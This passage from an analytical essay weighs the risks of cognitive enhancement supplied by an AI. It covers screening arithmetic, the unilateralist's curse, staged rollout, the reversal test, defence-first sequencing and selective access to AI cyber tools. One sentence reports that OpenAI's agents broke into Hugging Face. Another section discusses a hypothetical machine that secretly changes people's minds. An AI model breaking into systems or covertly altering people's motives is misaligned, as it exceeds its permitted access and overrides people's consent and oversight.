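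A gain in IQ alone does badly on those questions. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists the worry, without necessarily endorsing it, that enhancement might make people "more capable but not necessarily wiser". Tsvibt compares this to a three-year-old suddenly gaining an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control, in which case it would do little harm. A trait that nobody can measure is hard to increase, and a commenter observed that wisdom has no equivalent of the IQ test.

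### How many recipients a supplier can trust

Even if enhancement made nobody worse, a few recipients might already be dangerous. Suppose one person in a million wants to cause mass harm. The formula used earlier for easy nukes gives the chance that a group of recipients includes at least one such person.

| Recipients | No screening | Screening catches 90% | Screening catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
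| 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 10 million | Over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | Virtually certain | Virtually certain | Over 99.9% |

Screening that catches 90 per cent of dangerous people lets the supplier enhance ten times as many recipients for the same risk, but it is far from enough to make enhancing everyone safe. With eight billion recipients, the supplier would have to miss fewer than one dangerous person in 800,000 to keep the chance at 1 per cent.

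A screening test that wrongly rejects 5 per cent of harmless applicants also turns away about 55,000 of them for each dangerous one it catches. A government might accept that for access to a sealed laboratory, but it is harder to justify when the applicants want something that could transform their lives.

The figure of one in a million is only an illustration. Persson and Savulescu refer to a "tiny fraction" of humanity and give no number. For a very rough comparison, the Violence Project, an American research group, studied about 170 people who carried out public mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Several hundred million adults lived in the country at some point in those years, so these shooters were about one in two million.

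That rate could be too low, because it leaves out people who wanted to kill but lacked the means or the nerve. It could also be far too high, since most people who shoot strangers in one building may have no wish to kill a million people. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. If the true rate were one in a hundred million, there would be only a 1 per cent chance that a million unscreened recipients included someone who wanted to kill on that scale.

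*HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that early users of enhancement might be unusually reckless, selfish or willing to break norms. If applicants were ten times as likely to be dangerous as everyone else, that would cancel the whole benefit of screening that catches 90 per cent of dangerous applicants. To cause a catastrophe, though, a dangerous recipient would still have to devise a way to do it and be able to act on it before anyone stopped them.

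### Harm by people who mean well

The table includes only people who want to do harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a danger that remains even if everyone wants what is best for the world. When any member of a group can take a step alone, and each judges separately whether it is good, someone will take it more often than is best. The person who acts is likely to be the one who most underestimated the harm.

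Suppose 100 enhanced researchers each discover the same dangerous result and independently judge whether to publish it so that others can build a defence. Publishing would do more harm than good, but each researcher estimates its value with some random error. If the true value is two standard deviations of that error below zero, any one researcher has only a 2.3 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publication would help, but the chance that at least one of them publishes is about 90 per cent.

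Better reasoning would make each judgement more accurate. If it halved the typical error, one researcher's chance of a mistake would fall to about one in 30,000, and the chance that at least one of the hundred published would fall to 0.3 per cent. It would take more than 700 times as many researchers facing the choice to bring the risk back to 90 per cent. This is a good argument for enhancement, at least where the errors come from reasoning. But people also disagree about what matters, such as how much weight to give openness, and a gain in IQ wouldn't necessarily reduce those differences.

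Real experts do disagree this much. The American biosecurity board voted 12 to 6 on Fouchier's influenza paper, though both sides had seen the same evidence. If the six dissenters had been right about the danger and the decision had been left to individuals, any one of the other twelve could have caused the harm alone.

Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* lists group decisions, discussion before acting, and a norm of deferring to the rest of the group as remedies. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the central result depends on people being irrational. A rational researcher would see that her decision to publish makes a difference only if all the others have held back, which is evidence that publication is a bad idea. She should therefore demand stronger reasons than if she were alone.

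Enhanced people might be unusually good at this kind of reasoning. But to use it, a researcher has to know roughly how many others have faced the same choice. When a result is dangerous, most of those who held back will also have kept quiet about it, so she may reasonably believe she is the first to face it.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support a rule of conformity, a point Bostrom and his co-authors concede. People who ignored the consensus have often been right, and we would make far fewer discoveries if each one needed general agreement. That is a strong reason not to apply the rule to ordinary science, but a weaker one when a result could kill millions, because a good record over many small decisions is weak evidence about a rare, irreversible one.

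### The case for open access

The arithmetic favours giving enhancement to a small group, perhaps starting with people who build protections (see "Enhancing defenders first"). Tsvibt argues against restricting access on moral and political grounds. Morally, an effective method is so valuable that there is a strong duty to share it, although not necessarily at once. Politically, people would be justified in resenting a group that kept such a method for those it considered good, and the resulting conflict could make selection impossible in practice. This applies especially to embryo screening, which parents already use to reduce the risk of disease.

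A small group of recipients also poses dangers. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that an early group might form a close community whose members share the same mistakes and don't check one another enough, while everyone else trusts them too much. Ten thousand people far more capable than anyone else could also take power, and most of those who did might believe they would rule well. The 1 per cent in the table doesn't include this risk.

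An AI that was the only supplier could enforce a restriction, but it would still have to justify its decisions to the people it refused. If it enhanced one parent's child but not another's because it predicted that the second child might become dangerous, it would impose a large and lasting disadvantage on someone who had done nothing wrong.

### Whether an AI could judge character

An AI far more capable than any human would presumably judge people better than a psychologist with a questionnaire. It might notice lies that people miss, and with permission it could study an applicant's whole history or even their brain activity. Dangerous intentions may leave signs it could find. In the data on American mass shooters, nearly half had told someone in advance that they meant to do harm.

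Such warnings come after the intention has formed, but a supplier of permanent enhancement has to decide years or decades earlier. Suppose the AI could read present motives perfectly, but half of the people who would one day want mass harm didn't want it yet when they applied. The AI would catch only the other half. With a million recipients and the illustrative rate of one in a million, screening would reduce the chance of including at least one dangerous person from 63 to 39 per cent.

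To do better, the AI would have to predict how a person would change, and it would have no past cases to learn from because nobody has lived with such an enhancement. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that recipients might become overconfident because they were the cleverest people around, or antisocial if others persecuted them. Ordinary people would also find it harder to notice when an enhanced person was lying or mistaken.

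The supplier could avoid prediction by watching recipients and stepping in only when one of them was about to do something terrible. Persson and Savulescu imagine the most extreme form of this, a computer called the God Machine, though they don't expect anyone to build it. It monitors everyone's thoughts, and when somebody is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, it changes their mind without their noticing. It leaves petty theft and tax evasion alone, because interfering with freedom is bad in itself and justified only when it prevents a greater evil.

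Harris finds the idea horrific, and asks who could challenge or even review such a machine. Persson and Savulescu reply that an elected assembly could review it, but they would have the machine stop the assembly from ever permitting the killing of innocent people. The assembly's control would therefore be limited, and everyone would depend on that limit being right from the start. As described, the machine also wouldn't stop a researcher who publishes a dangerous result in the hope of helping, because that isn't the kind of gravely immoral decision it blocks. Persson and Savulescu mention that it could prevent unintentional harm too, but it would then have to judge the consequences of research as well as people's motives.

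### Changing motives

If the supplier can't find enough trustworthy people, it could try to make people more trustworthy. No existing drug does this reliably. Carter and Gordon mention oxytocin, a hormone that seemed to make people more trusting in a 2005 experiment. A larger replication in 2020, co-written by one of the original researchers, found no overall effect. Increasing trust is also a strange goal, since a more trusting person may simply be easier to recruit.

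Persson and Savulescu think altruism has a biological basis partly because, on their reading of the evidence, women tend to be more altruistic than men. They suggest that treatment could make men more like women in empathy and aggression. The UN estimates that about nine in ten homicide suspects worldwide are men, so if a treatment brought men's rate down to women's, the total would fall about fivefold. If the wish to cause mass harm fell by the same factor, the 63 per cent chance for a million recipients would drop to 18 per cent, but with five million recipients it would be 63 per cent again. The fall might be larger for mass killing, because men commit an even larger share of it. However, knowing that men and women differ on average isn't enough to work out how to treat an individual.

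More sympathy could also have bad results if judgement doesn't improve with it. Persson and Savulescu accept that sympathy is often misdirected, usually towards suffering close at hand. If someone felt the suffering of all living things intensely and concluded that the world would be better without life, their greater sympathy would make them more dangerous.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow doubts that "moral enhancement" is the right name. In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, he argues that the term assumes one disputed account of what it is to act morally, and that on this account alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana could also make people more moral. An AI that changed people's motives would have to choose between such accounts for them. It could limit the damage by aiming for something nearly every moral view accepts, such as an unwillingness to kill innocent people on a large scale, instead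 of trying to make people good in general.

### Freedom and consent

Harris's main objection is that moral enhancement threatens freedom. He writes that the space between knowing what is good and doing it is "entirely inhabited by freedom". Persson and Savulescu reply that freedom would survive moral enhancement on either of two views. If people can be free even though their actions are fully determined, moral enhancement would only make them do what they think right more often, as virtuous people already do. If freedom requires that their choices not be fully determined, no treatment could fully control them.

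This is a reasonable answer to the worry that enhanced people would be robots, but it doesn't show that anyone may enhance people without their consent. A surgeon who corrected a sleeping patient's eyesight without her consent would wrong her, even though she could do more afterward than before.

Persson and Savulescu want to protect the world from people who already have dangerous abilities, but relying on consent is difficult because those with the worst motives are the least likely to volunteer. This explains why, as Fenton notes, their 2008 paper endorsed compulsory moral enhancement. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* similarly describes their view that humanity's moral abilities must catch up with its cognitive ones for it to have a chance of avoiding disaster.

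A supplier of uplift is in an easier position because it only needs to worry about the people it enhances. It could offer a large gain in reasoning together with a moral change and let anyone decline both. A person who wanted to commit mass murder would have to give up either the wish or the enhancement. Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, defends the voluntary part of this proposal. He argues that it would be permissible for an imaginary man, Smith, to improve his own motives by biomedical means, but he leaves open whether others may develop or permit such treatments.

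The applicant has to understand what she is agreeing to, which is harder when a treatment would change her motives than when it would strengthen her memory. Her approval afterwards proves little, since a treatment that altered what she cares about could also make her glad that she had it. A far more capable AI could probably talk almost anyone into accepting. For her consent to be meaningful, the AI would have to explain the change in terms she could assess with her current values, and let her discuss it with people who have nothing to gain from her answer. Parents who choose an embryo can't obtain the child's consent.

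She also has to be able to refuse. If most doctors had accepted the offer, one who declined might lose her job, and the parent who wants to keep up with an enhanced child would face a different kind of pressure. The supplier could reduce this pressure by attaching the moral condition only to large gains in reasoning. A doctor could then get a better memory, which is less dangerous, without agreeing to change what she cares about.

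## Enhancing people in stages

A supplier that can't fully trust its recipients could enhance them in stages, raising general cognition in small steps with a check before each next step. This limits the size of each step but not the subjects a person can think about. A chemist who gains five IQ points reasons slightly better about everything, including poisons, so staging doesn't address premise 5. But it might let people notice trouble while the gains are still small.

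### The procedure

The supplier raises a group's ability a little, watches the group for a set period, and then uses a stopping rule to decide whether to take the next step or hold. The rule has to state what the supplier will measure, how long it will watch, and which result would make it hold. The supplier should fix the rule beforehand, because by the end of the period many people will be waiting for their turn, and somebody will be able to explain away almost any bad result.

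Enhancing people in small steps makes it easier for them to consent. In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) accept that a radical enhancement might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the original person. But they point out that nobody thinks it bad for children to grow up. Someone enhanced in small steps can judge each new enhancement with values that have barely changed since the last one, even if those values eventually drift a long way.

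A hold prevents the next step but doesn't undo a permanent gain or anything people have already worked out. So the supplier has to choose steps small enough that it could accept the result of the one that triggers the rule. The supplier also has to remain the only source, but after several steps, recipients might be able to design the next one themselves, and a human regulator might not foresee this.

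### What observation can show

If the rule tells the supplier to hold after the first mass killing, the hold may come too late. A long quiet period is also weak evidence of safety. If no attacks occur in *n* person-years of observation, the yearly rate per person could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). Suppose the supplier watches 10,000 recipients for five years and sees no attacks. The rate could still be one in 17,000 a year, which would mean 600 attacks a year among ten million recipients. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the supplier would have to watch the 10,000 for 300 years, or three million people for one year, and it would have to enhance all three million before it could start watching them.

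Some of what the supplier fears would also stay hidden. A recipient who works out a dangerous fact has reasons to keep it to herself, whether or not she means well. Harm may also take time to occur. If recipients who would eventually cause harm take ten years on average to do so, with the same chance each year, about 61 per cent of them will not yet have caused any by the end of a five-year watch.

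There may also be a threshold. If working out some fact takes an IQ of 160, a safe record at 130 is no evidence about what happens once people can work it out, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* notes that nobody understands the extremes of cognitive performance well. In his defence of enhancement, tsvibt observes that people can't learn by trial and error if the first error kills everyone. He concludes that such problems need more thinking in advance, and therefore more intelligence. But his observation also counts against any plan that relies on taking a step and seeing what happens.

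The supplier would learn more by measuring ability than by waiting for harm. At each step it could ask volunteers to reconstruct a hundred harmless results that it had withheld from them, much as Penadés tested the AI co-scientist with his group's unpublished answer. If the share they solved within a month jumped from 5 to 40 per cent, the supplier would know, before anyone was hurt, that secrets had become much less safe. This would test premise 4 directly, but it wouldn't reveal anyone's motives, and volunteers who wanted to go on to the next step might deliberately do badly.

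Small steps are also harder to measure. The Infinitesimal reports that one person's IQ scores on two tests taken 30 days apart differ by 8 points on average. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average gain of 15 points, the supplier needs about 16 enhanced people and 16 others for comparison. For a gain of 2.5 points, it needs about 560 in each group. Halving the step quadruples the number of people required, so the supplier can't make the steps tiny and still learn much from each one.

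### Two thresholds

An enhancement that looks small in one person can greatly increase the number of people who can do something difficult. Suppose IQ follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and that causing a certain harm requires a score of 130 while preventing it requires 145. The table shows what happens as everyone's score rises by the same amount.

| Gain for everyone | Able to cause the harm | Able to prevent it | Able to cause it, per person able to prevent it |
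|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 0.13% | 17 |
| 5 points | 4.8% | 0.38% | 12 |
| 10 points | 9.1% | 0.98% | 9 |
| 15 points | 15.9% | 2.3% | 7 |

A gain of 5 points doubles the number of people able to cause the harm, though it is smaller than the usual difference between two test scores from the same person. A gain of 15 points multiplies the number able to cause the harm by 7 and the number able to prevent it by 17.

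The ratios favour enhancement. They make tsvibt's argument that extra brainpower should favour the good more precise, and they count against Persson and Savulescu's argument, which relies on harming being easier than helping. In this example, the number of people able to do the harder task grows by a larger factor, so the easier it is to do harm, the more enhancement shifts the ratio towards prevention. The absolute numbers look worse, because in a population of a million, about 136,000 more people become able to cause the harm and only 21,000 more become able to prevent it.

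Which of these matters depends on how prevention works. If one discovery protects everybody, as a vaccine might, defenders only have to make it before anyone attacks. Suppose that without enhancement an attack and the discovery are equally likely to come first, and that each becomes more likely in proportion to the number of able people. After the 15-point gain, the chance that the attack comes first falls from 50 to 29 per cent. But if defenders have to stop every attack separately, and the share of people with destructive motives stays the same, they face seven times as many attacks. If one attack in a hundred got through before, they would have to reduce that to one in 700 to keep the danger the same.

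Real thresholds are unlikely to be this sharp. Training, persistence and equipment matter as well as IQ, several people at 130 may manage together what one person at 145 can do alone, and the score a task requires falls as public science advances. The advantage for prevention also depends heavily on assuming a sharp threshold. If a person's chance of being able to do either task is instead small but doubles with every 5 points, a 15-point gain multiplies the number of people able to do each task by eight. This is true however much harder prevention is, so the advantage disappears.

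The Infinitesimal gives a medical example of how a cut-off can mislead. In its simulation, choosing among ten embryos lowers a child's expected body mass index by only about one point but cuts the number of people above 40 by almost 45 per cent. Someone who moves from 41 to 40 still has nearly all the same health problems. Likewise, a person whose score rises from 129 to 131 joins the dangerous group in the table but has hardly changed.

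### The reversal test

These uncertainties may lead people to prefer leaving human intelligence as it is. Bostrom and Ord suspect that this preference often comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the present one. In one study they cite, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with a reliable supply, 60.2 per cent preferred their own service and 5.7 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of those other customers, 58.3 per cent preferred their own service and 5.8 per cent preferred the reliable one.

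Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test to detect the bias. Someone who thinks that raising a quantity and lowering it would both have bad consequences overall should explain why its present value can't be improved. Very few of the possible values of a quantity are local peaks, so it would be a surprising coincidence if average human intelligence were at one. Tsvibt applies the test to existential risk from AI, arguing that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk and the present level is unlikely to be the best one, so raising it would probably help.

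Someone who worries about rederivation can partly accept the reversal, because secrets would last longer if everybody were less intelligent. In the example with two thresholds, a 15-point fall would cut the share of people able to cause the harm from 2.3 to 0.13 per cent. But it would also cut the number able to prevent it from 1,350 to about 32 in a million, and it would damage medicine and much else. The test concerns overall consequences, and few people would choose the fall. Bostrom and Ord add that enhancement could also help people foresee and counter threats such as pandemics, so uncertainty about its effects isn't by itself a reason to reject it.

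The philosopher Clarke (2016) argues that opponents of a change can meet the test's burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlook, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think. *HIA and X-risk part 2* offers a reply to the test that does not require present intelligence to be ideal. Institutions, and whatever ability society has to regulate dangerous technology, have adapted to people as they are. The American arms-export rules, for example, rely on few people being able to work out blueprints from general scientific principles. A fast change could break such arrangements before anyone had replaced them. If the institutions also benefited less from enhancement than the people they regulate, they would fall further behind with every step.

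Bostrom and Ord reply that transition costs occur only once, while the benefits are permanent. This is a good answer for changes to school curricula and tax codes, but not for a transition that includes a catastrophe.

Bostrom and Ord offer a second test, meant to account for transition costs. In it, a poison in the water slightly damages everyone's brain, and people take a permanent gene therapy that exactly makes up for the damage. Years later the poison begins to disappear. Nobody would add more poison to keep intelligence at its old level, so ending up enhanced must be good, even counting all the costs of getting there. But intelligence rises gradually in this story, so the thought experiment supports a slow rise and doesn't show that a fast one would be safe. In a footnote, they accept that their original test is less conclusive about very large changes, because a wide range of values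 is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one.

During the twentieth century, average IQ scores in several rich countries rose by roughly 3 points a decade, and institutions coped. But many psychologists think that much of the rise was in the particular skills the tests use rather than in general reasoning, so it may not show that institutions could cope with general cognitive enhancement at the same pace.

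### Embryo selection as natural staging

Embryo selection would raise intelligence slowly even if nobody planned it that way. The estimates given earlier for choosing among ten embryos range from about 3 to 7 IQ points, and *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) found that extra embryos add very little. Better polygenic scores might not help much either. The Infinitesimal's upper bound on the gain is 6 points, while *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the science of 2016 and 2017, gives 9.

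Those two estimates differ mainly in one assumption. If *v* is the share of the differences in people's IQ that a genetic score can predict, about half of the score's variance is found among the embryos of one couple. The best of ten embryos lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, so the expected gain is roughly

15 × √(*v*/2) × 1.54.

With The Infinitesimal's figure of 14 per cent for *v*, this gives 6.1 points, and with 33 per cent it gives 9.4.

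*Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) concluded that selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within fifty years, though large effects could build up over generations. If 3 per cent of children came from selected embryos and each gained 6 IQ points, about 5.5 per cent of those children would score above 130, but the share in the whole generation would rise only from 2.28 to 2.37 per cent. Even if every couple took part and each generation gained another 6 points, a 15-point rise would take about 75 years.

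That gives institutions time to adapt, but it is a poor way to learn from each step. Parents will have chosen embryos for another twenty years or more before anyone can see what the first selected children do as adults. Nobody is applying a stopping rule either. Companies already sell polygenic embryo screening, although *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, which examined risk scores for breast cancer, warns that the long-term effects on children's health are still unknown.

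The slow pace might not last. *Iterated embryo selection*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a proposed method that would repeat sequencing and selection in the laboratory, fitting several generations into a fraction of the time a child takes to grow up. In theory it could raise a trait by several standard deviations, and for IQ, two standard deviations is 30 points. Forecasts for such large gains vary widely. In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one commenter estimated that a gain of 20 or 30 points was about 50 years away, but admitted that this was little more than a wild guess. Another thought that strong genetic enhancement might be technically possible within 5 to 10 years, with roughly $200 million to $1 billion in funding. The children would still have to grow up, whereas an AI offering enhancement to adults wouldn't face that delay and would have to slow itself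 down on purpose.

### What waiting costs

About 60 million people die every year. If widespread enhancement would eventually prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, delaying it by five years would result in about three million more deaths. A disaster that killed 15 per cent of the world's population, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, would kill about 1.2 billion people. If we count only lives, a five-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a disaster by more than a quarter of a percentage point.

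That is a low bar, but waiting doesn't automatically meet it. If the supplier spends the five years watching for an attack too rare to observe, the chance may not fall at all. The time has to go into something useful, such as testing how easily recipients rederive harmless secrets, adapting institutions, or building protections (see "Enhancing defenders first"). The number of deaths also rises with every stage. Ten five-year stages would mean 30 million deaths on the same assumptions, and each later stage would need its own justification.

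The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and it could be much too low. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could hardly have foreseen literature or music, and people today may likewise find it easier to picture new weapons than new benefits. The figure could also be too high if an aligned AI found many of the cures while people waited.

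A supplier that is unsure has a reason to withhold the next step, because it can provide that step later but can't take back a permanent enhancement or a discovery that somebody has already made. This reasoning works for a healthy thirty-year-old, who can have the next step in five years, but not for a patient who will die in two years.

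## Enhancing defenders first

Delaying enhancement makes people safer only if somebody uses the time to build protections. Defence-first sequencing means putting those protections in place before enhancement becomes widespread. A supplier could attempt this by enhancing nobody until the protections are ready, or by first enhancing the people who design vaccines, repair software or guard dangerous materials while everyone else waits.

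Building protections before enhancing anyone doesn't increase the number of people who could rederive a dangerous fact, but unenhanced researchers may be slow. Enhancing the builders first should be quicker, but every builder then becomes able to work out dangerous facts, and some will have to do so as part of the job.

Either plan succeeds only if the protection is working before anyone else has rediscovered the danger and can act on it. A vaccine design protects nobody until someone manufactures the vaccine. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability opens when somebody discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction, and closes when people can affordably keep the damage to an acceptable level. The aim of defence-first sequencing is to have the protection ready before the vulnerability opens.

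### Differential technological development

Bostrom set out the underlying idea in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thinks governments probably can't prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, especially if it needs no rare materials or big factories, but they may be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. They would slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the dangerous ones. He calls this differential technological development. In biology, for example, he would promote vaccines, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

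The order in which technologies arrive matters because the same invention can be survivable or ruinous depending on what is already in place. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, which is worth much more if it arrives before many countries have long-range missiles than after.

*Differential technology development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, recommends advancing technologies that defend against a risky technology, make it safer or replace it. The paper cites climate policy as a precedent, since governments have promoted low-emission technologies to reduce the harm from older ones. Similarly, a narrow tool for vaccine design could partly replace cognitive enhancement.

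This strategy requires someone to foresee what a technology will do and to influence when it arrives. Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, conclude only that both are "sometimes viable". An AI that was the only supplier of enhancement would have far more control over its timing than a government has over an industry's. But foresight would be harder, because the AI would have to predict what enhanced people might discover.

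*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* accepts that some technologies are antidotes to others, but assumes that nobody knows how risky a technology is before inventing it. If so, nobody can reliably choose a safe order in which to invent them. This is a serious problem for a plan that needs an antidote to a specific future weapon, but it matters less if one protection works against many weapons.

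Enhancement's own place in the order is unclear. *Existential Risks* treats a development as neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally, unless responsible countries get it first. Enhanced general cognition looks like such a development, so the case for enhancing people depends heavily on who is enhanced first. Yet Bostrom lists intelligence augmentation among the technologies most worth promoting, because it could help people reduce many risks. He concedes in a footnote that it can also help "evil persons", but thinks the benefits clearly outweigh the harms.

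Nielsen (2025) thinks that enhancing people is more likely to increase the danger than to reduce it. In *ASI existential risk*, he argues that a deep understanding of the world gives people power to do both good and harm, whether that understanding is in a brain or a machine. Neither he nor Bostrom measures how much enhancement would increase or reduce the danger. Enhancing defenders first is meant to secure the benefit Bostrom expects while giving would-be attackers less time to use their own enhancement.

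### The race between protection and rederivation

Suppose twenty people are looking for a dangerous fact. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it per year, or 1 in 100 if enhanced. Builders need three years to develop a protection, or one year if enhanced. The waiting-time model gives the chance that a searcher finds the fact before the protection is ready.

| | Builders take three years | Builders take one year |
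|---|---|---|
| Searchers not enhanced | 5.8% | 2% |
| Searchers enhanced | 45% | 18% |

A supplier that enhanced everyone would hope for the 18 per cent chance of losing the race shown in the table. The chance would be 45 per cent if the protection depended on slow trials and construction, because enhancement would then help the searchers but not the builders. If the supplier enhanced only the builders, and they did become three times faster, the chance would be 2 per cent.

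Most of the fall from 45 to 2 per cent comes from leaving the searchers unenhanced, which alone reduces the chance to 5.8 per cent. Putting protections first also leaves them unenhanced, so putting builders first adds only the fall from 5.8 to 2 per cent. The supplier has to weigh this smaller gain against the danger that a builder will misuse the enhancement.

The example optimistically assumes that the builders know what to protect against and start as early as the searchers. It also assumes that the protection works perfectly as soon as it is ready and that no builder leaks anything. It is pessimistic in one respect, since many finders would be harmless or unable to get the necessary materials.

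In biology, the time defenders have also depends on how quickly a technique spreads. Esvelt (2022) reports in *Delay, Detect, Defend* that other laboratories typically need one year to reproduce an advance from a leading laboratory. Undergraduates and people with moderate skills can do it after about five years, and high-school students after 12 or 13. A protection that took eight years to develop would therefore be ready before high-school students could reproduce the advance, but about three years after undergraduates could.

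Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is describing people as they are now. If a supplier enhanced everyone, undergraduates might catch up with professionals sooner, which would leave less time to build defenses. If it enhanced only the people building defenses, undergraduates would take about as long to catch up as they would now, but the defenses might be ready earlier.

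### Selected access to AI cyber tools

The closest real example is in cybersecurity. In 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found HAWK's weakness, to selected defenders first. OpenAI likewise limited GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to widen access through its Daybreak program. Limiting access this way puts builders first, because a tool that finds flaws can be used both to repair software and to attack it.

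The defenders' head start shrinks as other people gain access to similar abilities without the same restrictions. One likely source is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the time by which they trail the best closed models is a rough measure of the head start. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls this lag "preparation time". The research organisation Epoch AI measures the lag in general capability, and its collection *Open-weight models* also includes a later estimate for cyber capability.

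| Capability and period | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General, late 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Cyber, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Cyber, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

AISI's range for mid-2026 comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer network tests. The simulated networks also had no human defenders, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

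These figures show no clear trend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the general lag widened slightly, while AISI saw the cyber lag narrow. The later cyber estimate is back near the top of AISI's range, though the two organisations use different tests. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that an AISI official put the lag at five to seven months in June 2026. About half a year is a reasonable rough figure.

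A past lag may not predict how soon open models will match a sudden advance. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen. The models that GLM-5.2 matched were released before those jumps, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that CAISI and AISI judged Kimi K3, an open model that outperformed GLM-5.2, similarly. The defenders who received Mythos Preview may therefore have had a head start of more than half a year.

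When the defenders' head start ends, many attackers may gain the ability at once, because open models can be very cheap to use. AISI compared the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro with the older closed model Opus 4.5 on tasks that both solved every time. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

### What defenders can do with half a year

The lag gives defenders time to make repairs, but its length alone doesn't show how much they will fix. If they fixed 10 per cent of the remaining serious flaws each month, they would have fixed 34 per cent of the original total after four months and 52 per cent after seven, and an attacker would need only one of the flaws that were left.

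A software flaw also stays dangerous until people install the fix. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. Enhancing a programmer wouldn't shorten the time a hospital needs to test an update on its equipment.

Repairs can even help attackers. Epoch AI reports that the open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. The developers had already published the fixes, so anyone who understood the changes could rederive the flaws from them. The better attackers reason, the less time defenders have to install a repair everywhere after publishing it.

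Selecting defenders also leaves others out. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an unrestricted model, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web. A supplier of enhancement would also struggle to choose builders, because it can't know which hospital or software company will need a very able person first. Enhancing more builders would cover more of these organizations, but each addition makes it more likely that the group includes someone untrustworthy.

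The comparison with AI is imperfect. An AI that was the only supplier of enhancement could decide how long the defenders' head start lasted, but Anthropic can't do this because competitors can release open models. However, the supplier couldn't take a permanent enhancement back from a builder the way Anthropic can close a customer's account.

### Whether more ability favours attack or defence

If attackers and defenders both become much more able, the outcome depends on which side benefits more. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in a 2019 paper that, in several kinds of conflict, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, a small army can't guard a long border, so a small invading force can find a gap. When both armies are large, the defender can cover the whole border.

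Software flaws can follow the same pattern. Suppose attackers and defenders independently search a program that has 100 flaws. If attackers find a share *a* and defenders find and repair a share *d*, the expected number of flaws attackers can use is 100 × *a* × (1 − *d*).

| Attackers find | Defenders repair | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
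| 99% | 99% | 1 |
| 10% | 90% | 1 |

If attackers and defenders improve together, the number of usable flaws rises from 9 to 25 before it falls to 1. A supplier that enhanced everyone in stages and stopped halfway could leave the world at that peak. If it enhanced defenders first, they could repair 90 per cent of flaws while attackers could still find only 10 per cent, which would avoid the peak. This is one of the better arguments for enhancing defenders first.

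Even so, an average of one usable flaw leaves defenders vulnerable. If each of the 100 flaws has a 1 per cent chance of being usable, there is a 63 per cent chance that attackers can use at least one. Programmers also keep writing new code with new flaws, so the defenders' work never ends.

The pattern depends on defenders being able to cover nearly everything, as they might with a fixed border or a finished program. In biology, a vaccine may stop one pathogen and leave people exposed to another. Nielsen notes that attack and defence need not be symmetrical, and that a relatively simple weapon, such as a nuclear bomb, can be very hard to defend against. In such a case, even large gains in ability on both sides wouldn't necessarily help the defenders.

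### Protection without knowledge of the attack

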